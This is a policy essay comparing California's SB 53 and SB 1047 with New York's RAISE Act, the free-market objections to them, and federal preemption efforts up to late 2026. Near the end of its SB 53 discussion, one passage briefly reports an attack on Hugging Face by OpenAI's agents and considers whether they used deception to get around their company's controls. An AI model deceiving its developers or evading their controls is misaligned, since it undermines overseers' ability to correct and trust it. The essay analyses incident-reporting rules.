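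The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and must report back to them monthly. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. An engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

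Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

### What California dropped

| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | Dropped; large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Ability to shut the model down | Dropped |
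| Yearly independent audit | Dropped; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Signed yearly statement of compliance | Dropped |
| Duties concerning derivatives | Dropped |
| Identity checks on large customers of computing clusters | Dropped |
| Damages, and penalties based on the cost of training | Dropped; up to $1 million per violation |
| Board of Frontier Models | Dropped; the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions |
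| Incident reports within 72 hours | Kept, with 15 days and a narrower list of incidents |
| Published safety plan | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Kept, starting with a plan if the legislature funds it |

A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The difference is large for open-weight models. SB 53 lets a company publish any weights, as long as it follows its own framework. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open model appears to have no obligations under the bill, because a frontier developer is defined as a person who has used the threshold amount of computing, and the start-up has used only a little.

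Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it overlooked smaller models, and the complaint applies equally to SB 53, which he signed. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law's threshold excluded the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even though federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

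### New York's two RAISE Acts

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, passed in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models trained on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. But it had no shutdown or audit requirement and no whistleblower section.

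Hochul signed this bill on 19 December 2025 but wrote in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes to the bill followed pressure from the technology industry. Legislators introduced the replacement text in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

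| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
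| Unreasonably risky models | No deployment | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including events that only show a higher risk | 72 hours, using California's list |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Overseen by | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |

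The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies whole passages of SB 53 almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final text also preserved several provisions of the earlier bill. It still has no whistleblower section, but it is stricter than California's law in other ways. The new office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, and large developers pay its running costs.

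Large developers also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. This is the closest either law comes to requiring permission, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details. The text gives the office no power to reject a model for being dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

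### The supporters' case

Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write AI companies' existing promises into law. Anthropic endorsed it for much the same reason. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the company said the bill would formalise what it and other developers were already doing, and that without it companies might put growth ahead of safety. Anthropic stands to gain if the law makes its rivals spend as much on safety as it does. But holding rivals to the same standard is also the best argument for the law, because a voluntary promise is hard to keep when a competitor can save money by breaking its own.

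Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Wiener's press release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) that the law mattered as the first clear statement by an American jurisdiction that catastrophic risk from advanced models was worth taking seriously.

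The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) warned that the time to deal with severe risks might soon run out. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the act, answered the claim that it would drive companies away by pointing to New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies and its 2019 data security law. New York's banks did not leave, although leaving New York is harder for a bank than delaying a product launch there is for a software company.

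Some supporters of regulation thought disclosure was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies had already found people using their models for cyberattacks. This complaint has some merit, because SB 53 holds a company to its own framework but sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve. A company that promises little can therefore comply easily.

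### What the free-market writers said about SB 53

Steven Greenhut, who had written at least three columns about SB 1047, hardly engaged with its successor, SB 53. *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, his American Spectator column from the autumn of 2025, mostly discusses a vetoed bill that would have restricted children's access to chatbots. He calls SB 1047 "a convoluted mess" and complains that Newsom signed some "problematic" AI bills, but he never names SB 53. He describes another new law, on chatbot safeguards, as "mostly reasonable". Greenhut, who still worked for R Street, repeats its view that Congress should take AI policy away from the states.

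A second R Street column, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, does name SB 53. It opens by warning that the law's transparency reports could expose trade secrets and impose "heavy compliance burdens", and that some people think the law penalises paperwork instead of harm. The columnist then reveals that ChatGPT largely wrote the two opening paragraphs, and says he can't take issue with its summary.

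The joke works, but these are the column's only specific objections to SB 53, and the one about trade secrets is incomplete. The law lets developers redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A company might still worry that the description would give something away or that the state would dispute a redaction, but neither ChatGPT nor the columnist mentions redactions. In his own words, the columnist calls most of California's new AI laws "manageable for the industry" but worries that they will gradually suffocate ideas.

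Logan Kolas, director of technology policy at the American Consumer Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed both states' laws in *NY's AI laws won’t work. We need a national framework*. He argued that questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons belong to policymakers with national security expertise, meaning Congress. This is a sound reason to want a federal law, but a less persuasive one to object to SB 53, which asks California officials to receive reports and check whether companies keep their promises, not to judge how a weapon works. Kolas also wrote, before Hochul's rewrite, that the RAISE Act resembled SB 1047 much more than SB 53. He was right about that version, but the March 2026 amendments largely removed the resemblance.

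Adam Thierer of R Street attacked California and New York in City Journal in July 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. His only sentence on frontier models accused the two states of regulating beyond their borders and "citing amorphous safety concerns". The complaint about borders is reasonable, since both states wanted to bind developers based elsewhere. "Amorphous" is a poor description of New York's bill, which had already passed and defined critical harm by the number of casualties and dollars of damage. Most of the article covers other topics, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the more than 1,000 AI bills then pending across the country, a total that gives little indication of how many would affect a frontier developer.

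Thierer was more accommodating when he testified to Congress that September. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) asked for a federal law to displace state rules on frontier models, but suggested that Congress could consider "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules." So he could accept something like SB 53 from Washington, and he objected mainly to states writing such rules.

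Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, wrote later that year in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that small technology companies "won't survive this paperwork hell". They gave the example of a start-up that may pay more than $6,000 in legal fees for a simple change to its privacy policy. Their warning may be fair for some state laws, but SB 53 applies to a start-up only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

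### Writers who accepted it

The Reason Foundation, which publishes Reason, mostly supported SB 53. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* calls the law a better first step than SB 1047 and suggests it could be a model for other states. Dean Ball had also thought the bill was worth passing.

The foundation still worries that the computing threshold will go out of date. It cites a rule of thumb that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every 16 months. On that assumption, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2025 would need only an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25, four years later, and the law would not cover it. The Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them. The foundation also worries that the quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" that companies file whether or not anything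 has changed.

In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Hodan Omaar (2025) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, praised the law's incident reports and whistleblower protections. She thought the same provisions in a federal law could have been real progress, but argued that a state law would do more harm than good however well it was written, because other states would "imitate the idea but not clone the details". She also feared that Republicans in Congress would treat California's law as the most that Democrats could ask for, which would push any compromise further from it.

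New York soon imitated California's law, much more closely than she had expected. In February, Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that the two laws' "overwhelming convergence" had spared frontier developers the extra burden that critics of state regulation had feared. Carnegie isn't neutral, since its president helped lead the group whose report inspired SB 53, but the statutes' shared wording supports its conclusion. The two laws could still diverge if New York uses its power to write its own regulations, and other states may choose different rules.

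### Old objections to the RAISE Act

The arguments against New York's bill were much closer to those of 2024. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* reproduces a letter from several groups that had signed the letter against SB 1047, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and Chamber of Progress. The New York letter again contrasts speculative benefits with harms that are "all too real", a phrase also used in the earlier letter.

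The signatories objected to yearly independent audits and to fines based on a company's computing costs and number of employees. The bill that passed contained neither. They also said the bill would make developers answer for unpredictable misuse, like a carmaker blamed for every accident. Under the passed text, harm inflicted by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

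The letter cites New York's 2,000 AI start-ups as examples of the innovation at risk. *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, dismisses a similar claim about 9,000 start-ups as nonsense, because "exactly zero" of them would have had to do anything. One possible reply is that start-ups depend on models from large developers, as Stability AI's Brooks had argued about SB 1047. The signatories made this point briefly when they warned of a slowdown through "the entire AI stack".

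Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* raised a better objection. The bill didn't define an "unreasonable" risk, which left the attorney general wide discretion over whom to sue. Ball had a similar worry about SB 1047. The article also describes audits that the passed bill didn't require, and gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people seriously hurt, when the bill set it at 100 people. Hochul's amendments removed the ban that depended on the word "unreasonable", but they also gave a new office the power to write rules, so the foundation's broader concern about executive power applies to the final law too.

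### The two California bills as a test

SB 1047 and SB 53 are unusually easy to compare because the same California senator wrote both, and both target catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's provisions on liability, shutdown and audits. If the free-market writers opposed SB 1047 because of those provisions, their opposition should have weakened in 2025.

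Free-market criticism softened noticeably with SB 53. In these responses to the bill, no one predicted that it would end open-source AI or complained about kill switches or jail for honest mistakes. The Reason Foundation moved to qualified support, and Greenhut moved on to chatbots. The comparison with SB 1047 is imperfect, though, because leading developers had since begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which made a law requiring them cheaper to obey, and many free-market writers were busy with the campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws.

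The complaint that the harms were hypothetical also became much weaker, which is harder to explain. SB 53 addresses the same sort of disaster as SB 1047, and none had happened by the time Newsom signed it. Yet the Reason Foundation praised the law for building rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". The difference was that SB 53 demanded less in response. This suggests that some critics saw the lack of real-world examples as a reason to reject an expensive precaution, but not as a reason to do nothing. That position is sensible, but it is milder than that of the 2024 columns, which treated the catastrophes as science fiction.

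Other objections continued after the provisions that had seemed to cause them were dropped. Critics again cited compliance costs, though SB 53 requires far less than SB 1047 would have. They also warned again of a patchwork of state rules, a problem no state could have solved by writing a gentler bill. For writers like Thierer, the patchwork seems to have been the more basic objection all along. R Street's worry about trade secrets would have applied to SB 1047 as well, since that bill also would have required developers to publish a redacted safety plan.

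Albergotti quotes an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress who made the most interesting new argument, that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". ChatGPT's paragraph in the R Street column makes nearly the same point. In 2024, opponents had attacked SB 1047 for holding developers responsible for tangible harm. Someone who prefers ordinary injury law to any special statute can consistently make both objections, but that person would accept neither kind of frontier safety law, and it would be clearer to say so.

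OpenAI warned that California might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the state's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and grew to cause long lawsuits that delay housing. This is a good warning about how laws expand, and legislators could add to SB 53 later. But the lawsuits that made CEQA notorious often come from neighbours and other private parties. SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue for its civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation.

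Omaar's complaint that the $500 million revenue test punished companies for being large rather than risky was also new. A size test does exempt dangerous small companies, but it also protects the small firms that most of the other critics worried about.

### Cost and compliance by late 2026

The most specific estimate of compliance costs came from an opponent of regulation in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), a City Journal op-ed that the American Enterprise Institute also carried. The writer asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The writer took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable.

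These are guesses by chatbots about an early version of the bill that still required audits, so they deserve little weight. But even the highest figure is small for the companies covered. At an assumed $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that only just qualified as a large developer under the final law. The estimate leaves out auditors' fees and any delay to new models. A critic who thinks the law is expensive would need to show that it slows research, because the paperwork alone costs these companies little.

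The op-ed also argued that the real obstacle to a weapons attack is getting hold of dangerous materials. Controlling those materials is a serious alternative for chemical and nuclear weapons, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks, and neither would DNA screening.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but official information about how it is working will come later. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports and the first recommendations on the computing threshold are due around the same time. New York's first annual report is due from January 2028. Until these summaries and reports are published, outsiders can read what companies publish but can't easily tell what they have reported in confidence.

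Companies have also looked for ways to reduce the work. The New Republic reported that OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat it as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of conduct. SB 53 lets companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of California's if the state finds them at least as strict, but it does not let companies substitute a foreign code for any of its requirements.

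The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow the reporting duty is. It caused no deaths and no known damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its agents had used deception against the company to get around its controls, and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could plausibly have answered no and reported nothing to the state. SB 1047's broader list might have required a report even without deception. OpenAI published its own account in August, but under SB 53 a company would have a fair chance of lawfully keeping such an episode quiet.

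## The attempt to block state AI laws from Washington

Many opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act wanted Congress to displace state AI laws altogether, which lawyers call preemption, rather than have states write better ones. Supporters of preemption tried a budget bill in the spring of 2025, an executive order that December and an ordinary bill in 2026. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law.

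### A ten-year ban passes the House by one vote

The idea of having Congress block state AI laws was in print before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. On 21 September 2024, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argued in The Washington Times that Congress should claim the exclusive right to regulate AI development and then choose not to regulate it. He cited as a precedent a 1998 law that barred taxes on internet access for three years and that Congress later made permanent. That law is narrower than his proposal, because it still lets states prosecute online fraud, while his plan would have stopped them from requiring AI safety tests.

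R Street Institute's column *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (spring 2025) proposed two options for Congress. It could preempt state AI rules outright, with exceptions for areas such as education and law enforcement, or declare a "learning period moratorium" that would limit new AI mandates from both the federal government and the states.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main tax and spending bill. The clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Late changes limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted laws with criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*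 reports. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

Three days earlier on Lawfare, Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had objected that the provision would wipe out state laws without offering any federal standard (Hester and Marcus, 2025, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees*). Their examples included election deepfake laws in twenty states and any law that, like SB 1047, made AI companies liable for catastrophes. The exemption for criminal laws might have protected some of the deepfake laws, but it would not have covered SB 53, then still a bill, because California enforces that law with civil penalties.

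### The Senate strikes it out

Republicans were using a budget procedure that requires only 50 votes in the Senate instead of the usual 60, but under which every provision must directly affect the budget. The Texas Tribune explains that this is why Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for funding. A state could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole also put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

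Many Republicans opposed Cruz, including senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. His home state, Texas, had just enacted an AI law that would probably have cost it the money. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the committee, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents. In the House, which had passed the budget bill by one vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

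Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the final votes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

The vote count makes preemption look less popular than it was. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* notes that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. It also quotes Blackburn as saying that Congress shouldn't block state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" to protect children and privacy. She objected to blocking state laws without a federal law to replace them, and would have accepted preemption on other terms.

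### The case for one rulebook

The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* makes the constitutional argument most fully. It contends that because data crosses state borders, virtually all economic activity involving AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution places under federal authority.

This argument works well for frontier models, since a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that universal preemption was unnecessary for the time being, but they too found the case for federal regulation strongest in model development. The argument shows that Congress may act, but not that it should block state laws and then do nothing. A virus designed with a model's help wouldn't stop at a state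 border either, so the same reasoning supports a national safety law.

Critics of a patchwork of state laws argue that fifty sets of rules favour large firms, which can pay lawyers to follow them all. They usually count bills, which exaggerates the problem because most bills don't become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins report that most of the 107 state AI laws of 2024 were narrow. Many dealt with sexual deepfakes or political advertising, and others only set up study groups or funded research.

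The trade group also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group's economist assumed would follow.

For a small company that uses AI in hiring or lending, conflicting state rules could be a burden. Frontier laws add little to it, because they mostly apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The chatbots' highest guess was that the RAISE Act would cost a company $562,000 in its first year. As a rough worst case, if all fifty states passed laws so different that a company could reuse none of its work, the cost would be about $28 million, or 5.6 percent of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. But if other states copy California as closely as New York did, a company can do most of the work once.

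The last argument is that California's rules bind the whole country. In *Finally an Intelligent Human Approach To AI*, published in the American Spectator, Greenhut wrote that the state's huge market makes its rules "the de facto national standard". He's probably right about SB 53, since a developer is unlikely to write one safety plan for California and another for Ohio. But a national standard is only a problem if it is a bad one. The Reason Foundation, in its case for a moratorium, complains that states single out large developers for transparency rules, yet it has also suggested SB 53, which does that, as a model for other states.

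### Conservatives and state authority

American conservatives usually want states to make their own decisions, and Greenhut admits the tension between that preference and blocking state AI laws. He calls himself "a believer in federalism" and generally favors letting states experiment while the rest of the country watches. He makes an exception for AI because the technology is national or international, and he says that a state writing laws for everyone else "isn't real federalism".

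The exception is reasonable. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the economic theory that the most local government able to handle a problem should do so, provided it bears the effects of its policy. Californians don't bear all the effects of a rule that slows a model used in Florida. By the same theory, though, Floridians suffer if another state lets its developers be careless.

Greenhut compares AI to robotaxis. California's legislature has refused to let the state's 483 municipalities and 58 counties write their own rules for driverless cars, and he argues that Washington should restrain the states in the same way. But California regulates robotaxis itself, through state agencies that issue permits to the companies running them. The comparison supports a federal AI regulator at least as well as it supports a moratorium.

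Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at the history of earlier technologies and found that Congress seldom displaces state law without putting a federal rule in its place.

| Technology | What prompted Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules | Created a federal agency in 1958 with exclusive control of airspace rules |
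| Car emissions | California set limits; New York and Pennsylvania considered their own | Authorised federal standards in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, with waivers for California |
| Food labels | Many states considered labelling bills in the late 1980s | Set tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels | Barred state labelling rules and set a much weaker federal standard |

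The closest precedent for what Erwin wanted is the airline deregulation of 1978. Congress cut back federal control of the industry and barred the states from regulating fares, routes and services, but it kept a federal safety regulator for the airlines.

Vermont's food-labeling law is the best precedent for blocking a single state's law. According to the Carnegie account, however, Vermont's law might well have spread to other states, and it was also flawed, since experts broadly agreed that the food was safe. A free-market writer could say the same of SB 1047, but Newsom had already vetoed it.

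A moratorium on its own may also be unconstitutional. Hester and Marcus relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers not given to the federal government. That general objection is weak, because Congress plainly has power over interstate commerce. Fu and Phillips-Robins more specifically cite the Supreme Court's holding that Congress can't forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. Congress would have more trouble defending Erwin's plan, which would block state laws without adding federal rules, than a federal safety law that overrode state laws.

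The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) that the patchwork argument "rings hollow", because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all manage to live with local regulation. Cars and food are awkward examples, since Congress intervened in both industries after manufacturers decided they couldn't live with many different state rules. Sanders and Schneier's better reply was that the largest AI companies already comply with European rules that are much more onerous than any American state's.

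Free-market writers should also worry about what a single federal rulebook might contain. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. A company can leave a strict state for a friendlier one, but a single federal regulator's rules would apply in every state.

### The December 2025 order

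After the Senate vote, preemption moved to the White House. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text. Trump instructed:

- the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
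- the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and to deny states that have them the part of their broadband money that isn't for building networks;
- the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws;
- the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs;
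- his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

Greenhut had welcomed a leaked draft of the order, especially a sentence attacking California for a disclosure law based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". He called this "a correct read". The phrase about catastrophic risk matches a finding in SB 53 about the future models of smaller companies, which the law mostly doesn't regulate. The order Trump signed omits the sentence and names only one state law, Colorado's discrimination law. But it tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, which leaves room for a challenge to SB 53.

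The order is hard to reconcile with free-market complaints about the previous president. Cruz and Gramm had said Biden set a frightening precedent by stretching an emergency law to regulate AI. Trump was now using lawsuits and broadband grants to pursue a policy the Senate had just refused to enact. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Greenhut's column doesn't discuss whether Trump had that power.

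Even so, the administration got some results without winning in court. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI each sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder one before any judge ruled. The suits don't fully explain the change, because Colorado's governor had had doubts about the law from the start.

Utah's case is closer to frontier safety. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with added child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican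 state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

### Hawley, DeSantis and Reason

Republicans who opposed preemption did so for different reasons. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wanted to keep her state's law on AI-generated child pornography and called Cruz's plan "federal overreach". Fiefia thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He wrote a state frontier bill because Congress had not written a federal one.

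Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, were hostile to much of what the industry was doing. Reason's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis and Missouri Sen. Josh Hawley*, from September 2025, accused both of borrowing from Biden. DeSantis had announced an AI "bill of rights" whose name and language resembled those of a 2022 Biden document. Hawley had told a conservative conference that only humans should drive cars and trucks.

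Reason answered Hawley well. It cited an estimate by Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute that safer driverless vehicles could save more than 30,000 American lives a year, which is a lot of lives to give up to protect driving jobs. The comparison with Biden is weaker, because it tells readers who else held the view without explaining what is wrong with it. The article never discusses catastrophic risk. It praises Cruz for his bill on waivers from federal regulations.

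Reason later responded to a federal safety bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would have developers give the Energy Department detailed information about frontier models before releasing them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that the department could nationalise the technology if it thought a disaster likely enough, and that few people would build better models under that threat. This is a strong objection to nationalisation, but it doesn't apply to testing, which Congress could require without giving anyone the power to seize a company.

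### Which federal safety law did they want?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, including Rinehart and Greenhut, often said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. Proposals from the next two years show how far free-market writers wanted Washington to act. The last row of the table draws on two posts by Juan Londono of Cato.

| Proposal | State AI laws | Federal safety rules in exchange |
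|---|---|---|
| Erwin, September 2024 | Displaced | None required; Congress could pass narrow laws later |
| R Street, spring 2025 | Displaced, or paused | None promised; a pause would limit new federal rules too |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Paused for ten years | None |
| Reason Foundation, 2025 | Paused | Perhaps one day, but "that day has not arrived" |
| Thierer's testimony, September 2025 | Displaced for frontier models | Congress could consider transparency or liability rules |
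| Greenhut, late 2025 | Displaced | "Common sense" rules from Congress, if needed |
| Cato, October and November 2026 | Displaced | A light-touch federal law |

R Street's advice in 2024 and 2025, taken together, could have led to no new frontier safety law at any level of government. In 2024 it wanted California to leave the danger to Washington, and in 2025 it wanted Washington to take a learning period. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can hold both positions, but that is harder for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Erwin openly wanted Congress to preempt state laws without replacing them.

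Thierer and Ball do better on the test because each named rules he could accept from Congress. Greenhut shifted slightly in an early 2026 column, *California's AI Fight Has National Implications*, writing that the sooner Congress took on AI regulation, the better for the industry and consumers. He didn't say what Congress should require, but he finally mentioned SB 53, calling it "less restrictive, but less than ideal".

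Cato's posts are the clearest sign of change. Senator Cantwell's October 2026 framework for frontier AI included enforceable standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) replied that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". After the elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argued that the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but would need a law that could survive Trump's veto. He saw this as a chance for light-touch rules that addressed "core concerns" and left room for innovation. A year earlier, the Reason Foundation had seen no need yet for a comprehensive AI law.

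In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

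In exchange, the bill would impose real federal duties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Two years earlier, Greenhut had quoted Obernolte to play down such risks.

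The FRONTIER Act is the closest Congress has come to the trade that supporters of preemption had described, in which one national rule for the most capable models replaces state rules on the same subjects. A free-market critic could fairly object to the act's emergency power, because it would let a single official halt a company's research, which SB 1047 did not, and officials had used their discretion over new models clumsily that summer. But that is a reason to amend the clause rather than reject the act. Without a law of this kind, leaving the problem to the federal government means relying on voluntary agreements and executive orders.

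### After the November 2026 elections

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An exit poll found that AI and data centres had heavily influenced more than half of voters. Scott Wiener will be a member of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

On 19 November Trahan announced a change to the FRONTIER Act that reverses much of its effect on the states. The new version uses "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and any state law that protects people better remains in force. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. This version offers little to a writer whose main complaint is the patchwork of state laws, because a company would have to follow the federal rule and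 also check fifty states for stricter ones.

The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* now considers preemption by Congress "far less likely". But Democrats lack the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and are far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. The December 2025 order and its task force also remain in place after the election, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, so the administration can keep suing states.

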